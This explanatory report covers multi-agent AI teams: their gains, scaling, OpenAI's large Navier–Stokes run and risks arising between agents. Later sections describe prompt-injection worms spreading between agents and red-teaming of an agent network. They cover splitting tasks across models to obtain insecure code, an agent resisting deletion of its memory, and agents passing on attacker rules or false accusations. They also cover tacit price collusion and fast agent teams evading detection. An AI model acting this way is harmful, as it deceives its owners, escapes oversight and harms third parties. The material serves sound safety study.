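
The training compares eight teams' attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the average reward from each team's reward and divides by the standard deviation, then makes everything above-average teams wrote more likely, including their messages to each other. If four teams receive a reward of 0.875 and four receive 0, the successful teams score +1 and the others −1. An agent can therefore earn credit by helping a teammate succeed.

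After training, teams of four solved 93% of the pooling problems, compared with 35% for teams that only imitated successful attempts and 13% for teams in which each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list. Sending a number helps only the other agents, so many of the individually rewarded agents learned to read messages but send none. In most of the well-trained teams, each agent learned to make one announcement. These teams still solved some problems with 8 and 12 agents but struggled with 16, as expected from the formula.

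In the maze, removing messages lowered the success rate of four agents by 19 percentage points. Agents that shared messages had a smaller advantage over agents trained to work alone. This advantage was not statistically reliable with four agents and was about seven points with six. With many more agents, both methods approached 100% success.

Jha and colleagues used tiny models, with 0.6 billion parameters for pooling and 1.7 billion for the maze, and trained each version only once. The experiment shows that agents can learn to communicate without assigned roles, but the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. The pooling result also fails the usual test of equal access, because a single agent allowed to see all the numbers would only have to sort them. The team is overcoming a handicap created by dividing the information. That handicap is real when the agents belong to different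 owners, such as a buyer and a seller, but a developer who owns all the agents can often avoid it.

### Whether any of this is a new ability

Park and colleagues report the clearest case of a task that only a team finished. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. In the game LP85, none of 64 agents working alone completed every level. Teams of five agents, sharing notes in a common folder, completed every level in 13 of 20 runs.

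Zero successes in 64 attempts are compatible with a single-agent success rate of up to about 4.6%. Even at that rate, the best of five separate agents would succeed only 21% of the time, so the coordination gain is at least 40 points. Giving a single agent five times the usual allowance of actions did not help either, and it never exceeded 10% on any level. But when five agents had to share one agent's allowance, they did worse than a single agent, because none could explore enough to find anything worth sharing.

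Most games showed no such effect. Teams of five completed 4 of the 25 games, and their average success rate was 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Park and colleagues calculate that matching the 8.0% would take 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used. This supports the capability claim for Sonnet 4.6. But they note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do well on the benchmark, so LP85 was beyond a single agent using Sonnet 4.6, not beyond single agents in general.

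Wang and colleagues found similar limits. On the attention-layer kernel, eight of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents, so testing 100 agents separately would have underestimated what a team of the same model can do. But a better model could often replace teamwork. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent outscored the average team of ten Qwen agents on graph node classification and the formal proof. Such a team costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. When Wang and colleagues gave eight of the tasks to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen, teams still led on three, but by only 2% on one of them with 100 agents. Teams and separate agents tied on three tasks, and separate agents were slightly ahead on the formal proof.

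The eighth task was exploit development. With Qwen, ten teams reached 7 out of 16, and 100 separate agents reached 6. With DeepSeek, the separate agents led until both groups reached the maximum. On this one security task, coordination helped the weaker model slightly and did not help the stronger one.

It is also unclear whether these gains require several agents. A single agent might do as well by clearing its context and continuing from notes, as in Anchan and Sen's ledger task, if it had the notes from all its earlier attempts. The team's only remaining advantage would then be speed. The tests of longer solo runs don't settle this, because in them one agent kept going on its own line of work.

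### Tasks without a running score

These experiments use an automatic scorer to pick the best result at the end, which best-of-*N* also needs. Agents also use it during the run to decide which of each other's ideas to adopt. Without scoring during the run, bad ideas can spread through a team as fast as good ones.

Park and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official check runs only after the agents finish. One agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, two agents working together solved 60.7%, and the better of two separate agents solved 62.4%. Two of the 12 tasks in the forum experiment also had no official score during the run. In active learning, teams and separate agents scored almost the same. In load balancing, a single team did worse than the best of ten agents, though ten teams did better than 100 agents. In the robot experiment, Ilin and Richtárik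 let one version of the team merge all proposals without checking them first, and the plan got worse in about a fifth of the rounds.

These experiments are small, but their results agree with those for debate, where agents could not check each other's answers and discussion added little. They suggest that teams should gain most on work with frequent and reliable feedback, such as making code faster or completing a formal proof. Writing a business plan or a policy recommendation provides much less feedback. Agents can sometimes create their own, for example by writing tests, but they may then miss the same errors that the tests miss.

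Attacks on computer systems fall somewhere in between. An intruder usually learns at once whether a step has worked, which favours sharing. But agents in the forum experiment could submit repeatedly, often every two minutes, without penalty for failures. On a live network, each failure may alert the defenders, and a team that tries more things at once produces more activity for them to detect.

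## Whether adding many agents buys ability or speed

To find out whether extra agents add speed or ability, a researcher can give the smaller team more time. The extra agents added speed if the smaller team's score eventually catches up with the larger team's, and ability if it levels off lower. Comparing the teams only after the same number of hours can't distinguish these cases. Speed alone can still matter, because a defender who needs a day to respond can lose to a team that is faster than a single agent but no more able.

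### The parallelism exponent

Economists use a simple formula for how much faster a larger team works. If one worker's speed and hours both count as 1, then for *N* workers

$$\text{speed}=N^{\lambda},\qquad \text{total work}=\frac{N}{N^{\lambda}}=N^{1-\lambda}.$$

The parallelism exponent, λ, is 1 when adding agents wastes nothing and 0 when it doesn't help. For example, if one agent needs 40 hours for a job and ten agents together need 10 hours (100 agent-hours in total), the team is four times as fast, and λ is log 4 divided by log 10, or about 0.6.

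Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter because extra workers get in one another's way. AI agents can do the same by repeating work, waiting for results and reading one another's messages. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Understanding AI reports that he considers this close to economists' estimates for human teams.

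The table shows what Ord's range implies for teams of different sizes, compared with one agent.

| Agents | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Total work if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.7 | Total work if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 | 126 | 7.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 631 | 16 |

With 100 agents, a λ of 0.5 gives 10 times the speed for 10 times the total work, and a λ of 0.7 gives about 25 times the speed for 4 times the work. If one agent would take 100 hours and cost $100, the team would take 10 hours and cost $1,000 at a λ of 0.5, or 4 hours and $400 at 0.7. The uncertainty matters more as teams grow, and at 10,000 agents the two ends of Ord's range differ by a factor of about six.

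λ also depends on the task, so an estimate for one model on some tasks need not hold for others. Nor does a high λ show that agents coordinate well. If 100 agents search separately for a flaw in a program, and each has the same constant chance of finding one at every moment, the first discovery comes 100 times sooner on average than with one agent. That is a λ of 1 without a single message.

The formula also works only if one agent would eventually finish. None of Park and colleagues' 64 lone agents completed every level of the puzzle game LP85, so there is no single-agent time to compare with the team's. λ can therefore measure how much speed a team adds, but not whether the team has also gained an ability.

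### Anthropic's measurements with Opus 5.5

Anthropic varied team size and time in tests of Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the results in the model's system card, which describes its tests and safety measures. According to Understanding AI, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten, and larger teams added much less. After two hours, a team of 100 was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up with more time.

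A difference in speed would produce this pattern. With a λ of 0.5, 100 agents are 3.2 times as fast as ten, so ten agents would need about 6.3 hours to match what 100 do in two. With a λ of 0.7, they would need about 10 hours. The team of 100 would use 200 agent-hours in either case, while the team of ten would use between 63 and 100, so a company that could wait the extra four to eight hours would save at least half the cost.

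The small gain beyond ten agents is harder to interpret. If λ stays constant, going from 10 to 100 agents multiplies speed by as much as going from 1 to 10. The score may rise less because larger teams waste more effort, or because the remaining points are harder to earn. Only the wasted effort would be a weakness of large teams. Wang and colleagues found such a weakness on four tasks, where ten teams of ten beat one team of 100.

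A single agent may not catch up with ten given more time, even though smaller teams can catch up with larger ones. In Wang and colleagues' graph task, extra time barely helped one agent, while a team of ten did much better. These results come from different models and tasks, but they are consistent with the first few agents adding some ability and the rest adding mostly speed.

### What OpenAI's 10,000 agents did

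The largest known team of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had found a smooth flow that develops a singularity.

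Its theorem, as *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates it, covers a fluid that starts at rest. For any positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a limited region, that produces a velocity *u* with

$$\sup_{t<1}\lVert u(t)\rVert_{L^2}<\infty,\qquad \limsup_{t\uparrow 1}\lVert u(t)\rVert_{L^\infty}=\infty.$$

The first condition means that the fluid's energy stays bounded, and the second means that its maximum speed becomes unbounded as time *t* approaches 1. The theorem proves versions C and D of the official problem, which allow an external force. It doesn't settle the question for a fluid without one.

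OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff began the run on 1 September with an unreleased model that the company calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. This led OpenAI to move agents from other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes and show them the solution to the easier problem.

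OpenAI carried ideas between the groups and switched the agents to a further trained version of the model during the run. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write a version of the proof that a computer could check.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million.

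### Whether the proof holds

OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but they find that it doesn't follow the written argument. In one lemma, for example, the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the code uses *m* + 5. A later estimate is also stated and proved differently.

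The code therefore cannot verify the written proof, although Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

Lei and Ren (2026), two mathematicians at Fudan University, have since worked through the written argument and rewritten it more readably in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and *Part II*. The proof starts with a shrinking vortex that almost satisfies the equations but leaves an error that grows without limit as the singularity approaches. Small, rapid oscillations cancel most of this error on average. Repeated corrections reduce what remains until a smooth force can account for it.

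Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they replaced some of OpenAI's steps with simpler ones, which suggests they understood the proof well enough to rebuild it. Their two preprints are the best support for the written argument, and the Lean code is the best support for the theorem.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November. They say the singularity can form without any outside force. But Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that they had not released a numerical calculation the proof depends on.

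### How much the 10,000 agents contributed

Finding a correct proof with 10,000 agents doesn't show that OpenAI needed that many. Noam Brown told Dwarkesh Patel that he had no evidence it did, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not run that comparison because it would cost too much. According to Understanding AI, Brown said "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and credited the strength of the model instead.

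If Ord's range held for this problem, 1,000 agents would have needed roughly 12 to 18 days, compared with the 88 hours that 10,000 agents took, and one agent would have needed roughly one to six years. These estimates assume that a single agent could find the proof at all, that a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol applies to a stronger model, and that all 10,000 agents worked throughout.

Brown's percentage is hard to test, because if the proof required both a strong model and many agents, removing either would have prevented it. It would be more informative to run the same model with 100 or 1,000 agents, to see how much the number of agents mattered, and to run 10,000 agents on an older model, to see how much the model mattered. OpenAI's run included neither test, and staff also changed the model, the hints and the division of agents during the run.

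Some related work used far fewer agents or more human expertise. OpenAI's solution for fluids without viscosity used nearly 100 agents and about 5,000 agent-hours. In early September, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced solutions to three simpler problems related to Navier–Stokes. Understanding AI reports that Buckmaster saw their work as evidence that a mathematician and a language model could now do this much in a month. These examples support Brown's view that a strong model matters more than an enormous team, but they can't show that a small team would have solved the harder problem.

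### Naam's case against very large teams

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that parallel agents add speed but little intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He bases this on how quickly returns diminish. If output grows as *N* to the power λ, where *N* is the number of agents, doubling output takes 2^(1/λ) times as many agents, which is 4 times as many when λ is 0.5, 32 times when it is 0.2, and 1,024 times when it is 0.1. Logarithmic growth eventually becomes slower still, because each tenfold increase in agents adds a fixed number of points. Naam thinks the clearest experiments with larger teams show logarithmic gains or worse.

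Ord is challenging the prediction that AI systems will soon improve themselves at an accelerating rate. He cites a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Another model, by Alan Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4, so 100 times the labour would make software improve about 570 times as fast, compared with 10 to 25 times under Ord's range.

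Naam also cites figures from OpenAI's own research, where each researcher's token use rose 124-fold but the number of experiments each one ran rose by only 60%. If experiments grow as a power of token use, the exponent is about 0.1. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parallel agents, because experiments also need chips and researchers may have used the extra tokens for other work. Naam concedes that the data are limited and that returns may improve, but for now he doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

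Naam's curves and Ord's estimate conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. If each tenfold increase in working time adds ten points to an agent's test score, and λ is 0.5, then 100 agents are ten times as fast as one and score ten points more. Gaining another ten points takes a team of 10,000. As the team grows, its speed follows a power law and its score follows a logarithmic curve.

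The strongest reply to Naam is that speed can produce ability indirectly. Understanding AI argues that agents running AI experiments do not become more intelligent themselves, but their findings can improve the next model. The relevant measure is then the team's research speed, not its score on a fixed test. If Ord's range held for a million agents, they would work between 1,000 and 16,000 times as fast as one, though nobody has tested the range with that many agents.

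λ may also be higher for AI research than for other tasks. Teams did best in Park and colleagues' experiments on long tasks with progress they could check, and much AI research fits that description. Training agents to cooperate might raise λ further. Naam's answer is that parallel agents can search through many variations of a known method but may not find the new concepts that he thinks sustained self-improvement will need.

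Both sides should account for a point in Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Forecasts usually estimate how fast the supply of research effort will grow, but they should also estimate how fast people will learn to use more of it at once. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce very rapid progress, but argues that the usual evidence is incomplete, especially for predicting when it will happen.

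Naam has the better case about fixed tests, where small teams already capture most of the gain. His conclusion about AI research is less secure, because no one has published a measurement of λ for a whole research programme. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the argument matters much while models keep improving. A company that gets a stronger model every few months gains ability whether or not large teams of agents add any.

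### When speed changes the risk

When a task has a deadline, added speed can let a team complete work that a single agent could not. Suppose a break-in takes one agent 100 hours, and a company's security staff remove an intruder 24 hours after the first alert. An alert in the first 76 hours will stop the agent. With a λ of 0.5, a team of 100 finishes in 10 hours, so the staff are too late even if they get an alert in the first minute. Testing with only one agent would make the company's network look much safer than it is.

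The same team does ten times as much work in total, so it also leaves more traces. If each hour of an agent's work has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alert, the single agent sets one off in about 10% of attacks, and the team in about 63%. These alerts do not help staff who need a day to respond, but they would help a system that cuts off an intruder within minutes. Against such a system, the slower, quieter agent might do better.

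Some steps of an attack, such as waiting for an employee to open a message, also take the same time however many agents there are. And if the attack depends on one lucky discovery, 100 agents that never communicate could beat the deadline too. In that case the danger comes from numbers and speed, which is the scale claim, and beating the deadline would not be evidence that the agents can do something new together.

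AI research has slow steps too. If extra agents cannot shorten a share *s* of a project's time, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N^{\lambda}}.$$

For example, if a third of a project's time goes to waiting for training runs to finish, 100 agents with a λ of 0.5 make the project 2.5 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than three times as fast. Brown does not expect parallel agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold soon but did not rule out a threefold increase, according to Understanding AI.

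Even a threefold increase would matter for safety, because a year of progress would take four months. If a developer now releases a model every six months and spends two months testing each one, the interval between models would shrink to two months, all of it taken up by testing. The developer would then have to test faster, test less or delay releases. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates more of its own development. He argues for slowing down now, so that developers have the security and oversight they will need to stop later.

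Human review can fall behind in the same way. A reviewer who needs two minutes to check an action can check 30 an hour, which is enough for one agent that takes 20 important actions an hour. A hundred such agents take 2,000, so the reviewer could check 1.5% of them, and checking them all would take 67 reviewers. If an agent makes a harmful change and someone notices ten minutes later, the agents will have taken more than 300 other actions by then, some of which may build on the change.

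AI can already produce mathematical proofs faster than mathematicians can understand them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's system found and formally checked its Navier–Stokes proof in less than five days, but mathematicians were still trying to follow it two months later. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI.

Programs can sometimes keep up with checking when people cannot. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, ran to 17 million lines of Lean, yet independent mathematicians reported a day after its release that several checking programs had accepted it. This was possible because Lean defines exactly what counts as a valid step, but no such definition exists for whether an agent should delete a file, send an email or make a payment. A company can make agents wait for approval before they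 take such actions, but then one reviewer limits the whole team to 30 such actions an hour, whether it has two agents or 10,000.

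## Harms that arise only between agents

Asking a person to approve risky actions works only if the reviewer can tell which actions are risky. When several agents act on the same thing, their actions can each be acceptable but cause harm in combination. Reid and colleagues make the general claim that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together.

### Three refunds for one order

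Suppose the shop from the earlier examples lets three agents compensate customers. The support agent handles complaints, the delivery agent handles late parcels, and the loyalty agent looks after regular customers. Each may pay up to $50 on an order without approval, and the owner doesn't want to pay more than $100 on any order. A regular customer then reports that a parcel came late and the product inside was faulty. Each agent pays $50, and the shop loses $150. No agent broke a rule, and a tester who examined each one alone would have found nothing wrong.

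If *n* agents can each spend up to *l*, and the owner can tolerate a total of *L*, the individual limits guarantee safety only when

$$n\,l\le L.$$

The owner could lower each agent's limit to $33, but then no agent could pay $50 to a customer who had one serious problem. With 100 agents, the limit would be $1. A shared limit of $100 per order works better if the framework keeps a running total and checks every payment against it.

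A single agent with all three duties might also pay three times. But its earlier payments would be in its context, so it would have the information it needed to stop. The three agents lack that information unless someone arranges for them to share it.

The claim about safe collections is therefore logically correct, though the example doesn't show how often such harms occur. The claim also depends on what "safe" means. If a safe agent is one that causes no harm whatever the other agents do, then safe agents form a safe collection. But few useful agents could meet that standard, and a tester can't check whether an agent meets it without knowing what the others might do.

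### Two ways to classify the failures

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when the shop's checkout and tax agents used different units for prices. Conflict happens when their goals differ, and collusion happens when they cooperate where they should compete, such as in a market.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a February 2025 summary of its work, also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Two concern what agents know and whom they can trust. One agent may have information that another lacks, and agents may be unable to make promises that others can rely on. Three concern how a whole population behaves. A small change in who talks to whom can have large effects, competition can favour badly behaved agents, and agents that adapt to one another can set off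 feedback loops. The other two are new security weaknesses and "emergent agency", in which a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack.

According to the summary, most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, so the list was largely a forecast. Experiments now support parts of it, especially on security and network structure. The case for emergent agency still rests mostly on argument, at least for goals. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), Matija Franklin of Google DeepMind cites the philosopher Christian List, who holds that the best way to understand a company or a state is as an agent with its own goals. This view may help a court decide whom to hold responsible for what a team of AI agents does, but it isn't evidence that any current team has a goal its members don't share.

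Reid and colleagues cover the narrower case in which one organisation controls all the agents. They describe six failure modes, mostly with invented examples. The table lists these failure modes beside the measurements from earlier sections.

| Failure mode | Example | Experimental evidence | Could one agent fail this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and others order materials to match | Rounding errors spread between agents in Kim and colleagues' hybrid teams | Yes, from one of its steps to the next |
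| Communication failures | A grid agent calls a substation "stable", and another agent announces that the power is back | Coordination errors at rates of 1.8% to 12.4% in Kim and colleagues' teams | Only if it misreads its own notes |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud detectors built on one model miss the same scheme | 18 of 30 agents chose the same name in Anthropic's test | Yes, but nobody would mistake it for five opinions |
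| Conformity bias | A panel adopts the first agent's marketing plan | Discussion lowered accuracy in Choi and colleagues' debates | No, though it can defer to a user |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent doesn't realise that a teammate lacks a tool | Mostly case studies and argument | No |
| Mixed motives | Departments' agents compete for a limited resource | Anthropic's agents flooded a job system with 2.4 million requests | No |

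Reid and colleagues also rate these risks for different kinds of system. They consider cascading errors a high risk even in a system that works like a single agent, but the other five risks appear only in systems with an orchestrator and separate workers, or in looser groups of agents. Mixed motives become a high risk only when departments run their own agents independently.

Most measurements in the table concern wrong answers and wasted work. They are good evidence that interaction changes how a system fails, but a wrong answer in a test is very different from a serious accident. The experiments more relevant to safety involve attackers or agents with different owners.

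### How an instruction spreads

An AI agent receives its owner's instructions and the text of an email in the same form, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in something the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. If the hidden instructions also include forwarding them to other agents, the attack can spread like a computer worm.

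According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an earlier project called Morris II showed that a worm can spread through applications built on language models, and another, Prompt Infection, showed the same for agents that message one another. The paper's own worm spread from one agent framework to another without any action by a person. It travelled in files that agents save and later reread, so clearing an agent's context may not remove it.

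A formula from the study of epidemics shows what the network adds. Suppose *m* other agents read each affected agent's messages, and each reader obeys the hidden text and passes it on with probability *q*. The average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect is

$$R=mq.$$

If *q* is 2%, a tester who tries the text on a lone agent will see it fail 98 times out of 100. With ten readers per agent, *R* is 0.2, and one affected agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*), or 1.25, affected agents in total, including itself. With 100 readers per agent, *R* is 2. The number of newly affected agents then tends to double with each round, and the text has about an 80% chance of spreading widely. Both networks use the same model, so a tester who has measured *q* correctly also needs to know *m*, the number of readers per agent, to estimate how far the text will spread.

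The formula assumes that each agent responds independently, but a text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on most other copies. In the extreme case, an average of 2% means that 98 texts out of 100 affect no agents and the other two affect every agent that reads them. An attacker with access to the same model could search for such a text in advance.

Microsoft Research tested attacks on a working network in *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026). According to *What Red-Teaming Misses When Agents Talk to Each Other*, a blog post about the study, the network was an internal platform with more than 100 agents that ran all the time, each representing a person. The agents interacted through forums, private messages and a marketplace with a reputation system. The post describes four kinds of attack that testing a single agent could not reveal, because they exploit ordinary behaviour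 such as forwarding messages and seeking agreement.

Microsoft contrasts this network with its earlier simulated marketplace. In the marketplace, prompt injections often worked on smaller models such as GPT-4o but almost never on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the network, single malicious messages spread even when the agents used models as strong as GPT-5. This suggests that a network is harder to defend, but the two tests also used different models. A cleaner test would send the same message to the same model, once alone and once among other agents.

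A lone agent with the same access would also obey the hidden text, because the weakness is in the single model. Only the spread requires other agents, and improving the model can stop that too. In the network with 100 readers per agent, lowering *q* from 2% to 0.5% brings *R* down to 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. Cutting the number of readers per agent from 100 to 25 while *q* stays at 2% has the same effect.

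### Six agents and twenty researchers

The most detailed record of agents misbehaving around other agents comes from a two-week experiment in early 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, storage and virtual computers, and put them in group chats on Discord. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then tried to make them misbehave.

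Shapira and colleagues describe 16 cases but give no failure rates, because they wanted to find out which failures were possible. In most cases, a person misled a single agent. For example, one agent refused to tell a stranger a Social Security number but sent the stranger the full email containing it. No other agent was involved, so the failure came from the model and its permissions.

Several other cases involved more than one agent. In the most serious, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a set of rules for the group chat and save a link to them. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added "holidays" on which Ash should behave in particular ways. Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues argue that this extended the researcher's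 control to a second agent. But they don't report that the second agent followed the rules, so the case is better evidence that agents can pass on harmful instructions than that the agents receiving them will act on them.

The experiment contains less evidence that agents persuade one another of falsehoods. In the closest case, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents asked the Discord account whether it belonged to their owner, accepted its answer, and agreed with each other that the email was a trick. Their conclusion was correct, but the check was unreliable because an impostor using the account would have given the same answer.

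Arithmetic shows why Doug and Mira's agreement was such weak evidence. If a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two agents with separate evidence are each right 80% of the time, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If both rely on the same account's word, they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree. But Doug and Mira had each rejected the email on their own, and talking made them more confident without changing what they did. One agent alone could also have made the same circular check.

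Ash also helped to spread a false accusation. A researcher posing as its owner told it that a person, whom the researcher had made up, was planning violence. Ash emailed the warning to all its contacts, and several people wrote back within minutes to ask about it. Such an accusation could harm a real person, but a lone agent with the same address book could have spread it too. The debates in which agents talked one another out of correct answers are stronger evidence of harms that arise only between agents. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, another agent tried to change Ash's mind and failed. A researcher was pressing Ash to delete its memory file, and the other agent argued that losing its memories would not be the same as dying, but Ash still refused.

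A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question, and the two were stuck in that conversation for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, as many as 30 of the order lookups in the shop example, so the cost was small. This kind of loop needs two parties, but two automatic out-of-office replies can also loop, and email programs prevent that with simple rules. Ash could also waste resources by itself. When a researcher asked it to monitor one file, it started two background programs that would never have stopped.

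People can easily blame interaction between agents for behavior that has another cause. In an earlier incident, the owner of two agents saw them reply to each other repeatedly, assumed they were in an endless loop, and shut Flux down. A person had actually been prompting them every few messages.

Interaction sometimes made the agents safer. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, and Doug refused but Mira did it. When the two later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was testing how much access they would give away, and Mira said it would stop complying. Nobody had asked them to discuss the requests, and Mira would not have received the warning if it had been the only agent. Mira's statement does not establish that it stopped, since the agents did not always do what they said they would. Ash announced more than a dozen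 times in one conversation that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $6, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $10, they split the customers and each earns $200 a day. A seller that drops its price to $9 gets all the customers and earns $300, but only until the other responds. If both then end up charging $7, each earns $50 a day.

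Let *δ* be the chance that the two will still be competing the next day. Keeping the price at $10 pays at least as well as undercutting when

$$\frac{200}{1-\delta}\ge 300+\frac{50\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is true whenever *δ* is at least 0.4. Two agents that change their prices every day and expect to stay in business would easily meet this condition. Each can work out from the other's past prices that a cut will not pay, and customers go on paying $10.

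*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes experiments in which pairs of GPT-4 agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, and changing a few harmless-looking phrases in their instructions altered how high the prices went. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a simulated market with two sellers is much simpler than a real one. But the effect does not depend on the model making a mistake, and a more capable agent may be better at recognising that a price war would cost it money.

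The relevant comparison here is with two agents that can't react to each other's prices, for instance because each sees only its own sales. If prices fall under that restriction, the interaction between the agents was keeping prices high. The usual comparison with a single agent is misleading because one agent that set prices for both sellers would have a monopoly and would also charge $10.

Permissions don't offer an obvious remedy either, because every seller is allowed to choose its own price and look at its competitors' prices, and there are no secret messages to block. A regulator could compare prices with costs across the market, but no seller's log would contain an agreement. A Microsoft Research project aims to classify patterns of collusion among agents and develop ways to reduce it.

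### Tasks split into harmless parts

An agent that sees only part of a task may help with something it would refuse to do as a whole. A small example from an office shows how harmless parts can add up. Suppose a company's personnel agents may give managers the average salary of a team, but never one person's salary. On Monday, one agent tells a manager that a team of ten earns an average of $60,000. On Tuesday, after one person has left, another agent says that the remaining nine earn an average of $58,000. The manager can multiply and subtract:

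$$10\times 60{,}000-9\times 58{,}000=78{,}000.$$

The person who left earned $78,000. Both answers followed the company's rule, and neither agent had enough information to see the problem.

Attackers have used the same method deliberately, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested a version with two different models, one that was capable but refused harmful requests and one that was weaker but less careful. They gave the capable model the difficult but harmless parts of a task and the weaker model the easy, harmful parts. Together, the models produced harmful results, such as deliberately insecure code, much more often than either did alone.

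Neither model showed this ability when tested separately, so the result supports the capability claim for those models and tasks. But the models didn't need to interact as agents, since a person could get the same result by copying text between two chat windows. Splitting a task doesn't always require two models either. Someone who wants the missing salary can ask one agent both questions in separate conversations, and it will be no more able to connect them than two agents would be.

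The harm therefore arises because no context contains the whole task, which can also happen without several agents. A company that keeps all its agents' answers in one log can look for combinations that reveal too much, if it knows which combinations matter. An AI provider can do the same for all the requests from one account, but neither can do it if the user sends half the requests to a different provider.

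### Whether this needs a field of its own

Researchers who want a separate field for these problems point mainly to agents with different owners. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) ask readers to imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and return with a full catch. They then ask how many boats will turn back next time. If a tenth of the captains who turned back stopped doing so after each warning, 48 boats would turn back at the seventh.

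Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose behaviour cannot be made predictable by making each agent safe. They expect such swarms because a group of well-behaved agents may still behave badly together, and because no open environment will contain only well-behaved agents. The shop's three refunds illustrate the first reason, and the fishing boats illustrate the second, since ten captains ignored the warning from the start. Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential, but they want equal investment in the rules and incentives that shape how agents deal with one another. Agents so far have few equivalents of the laws, reputations and social norms that make restraint worthwhile for people even when others cheat.

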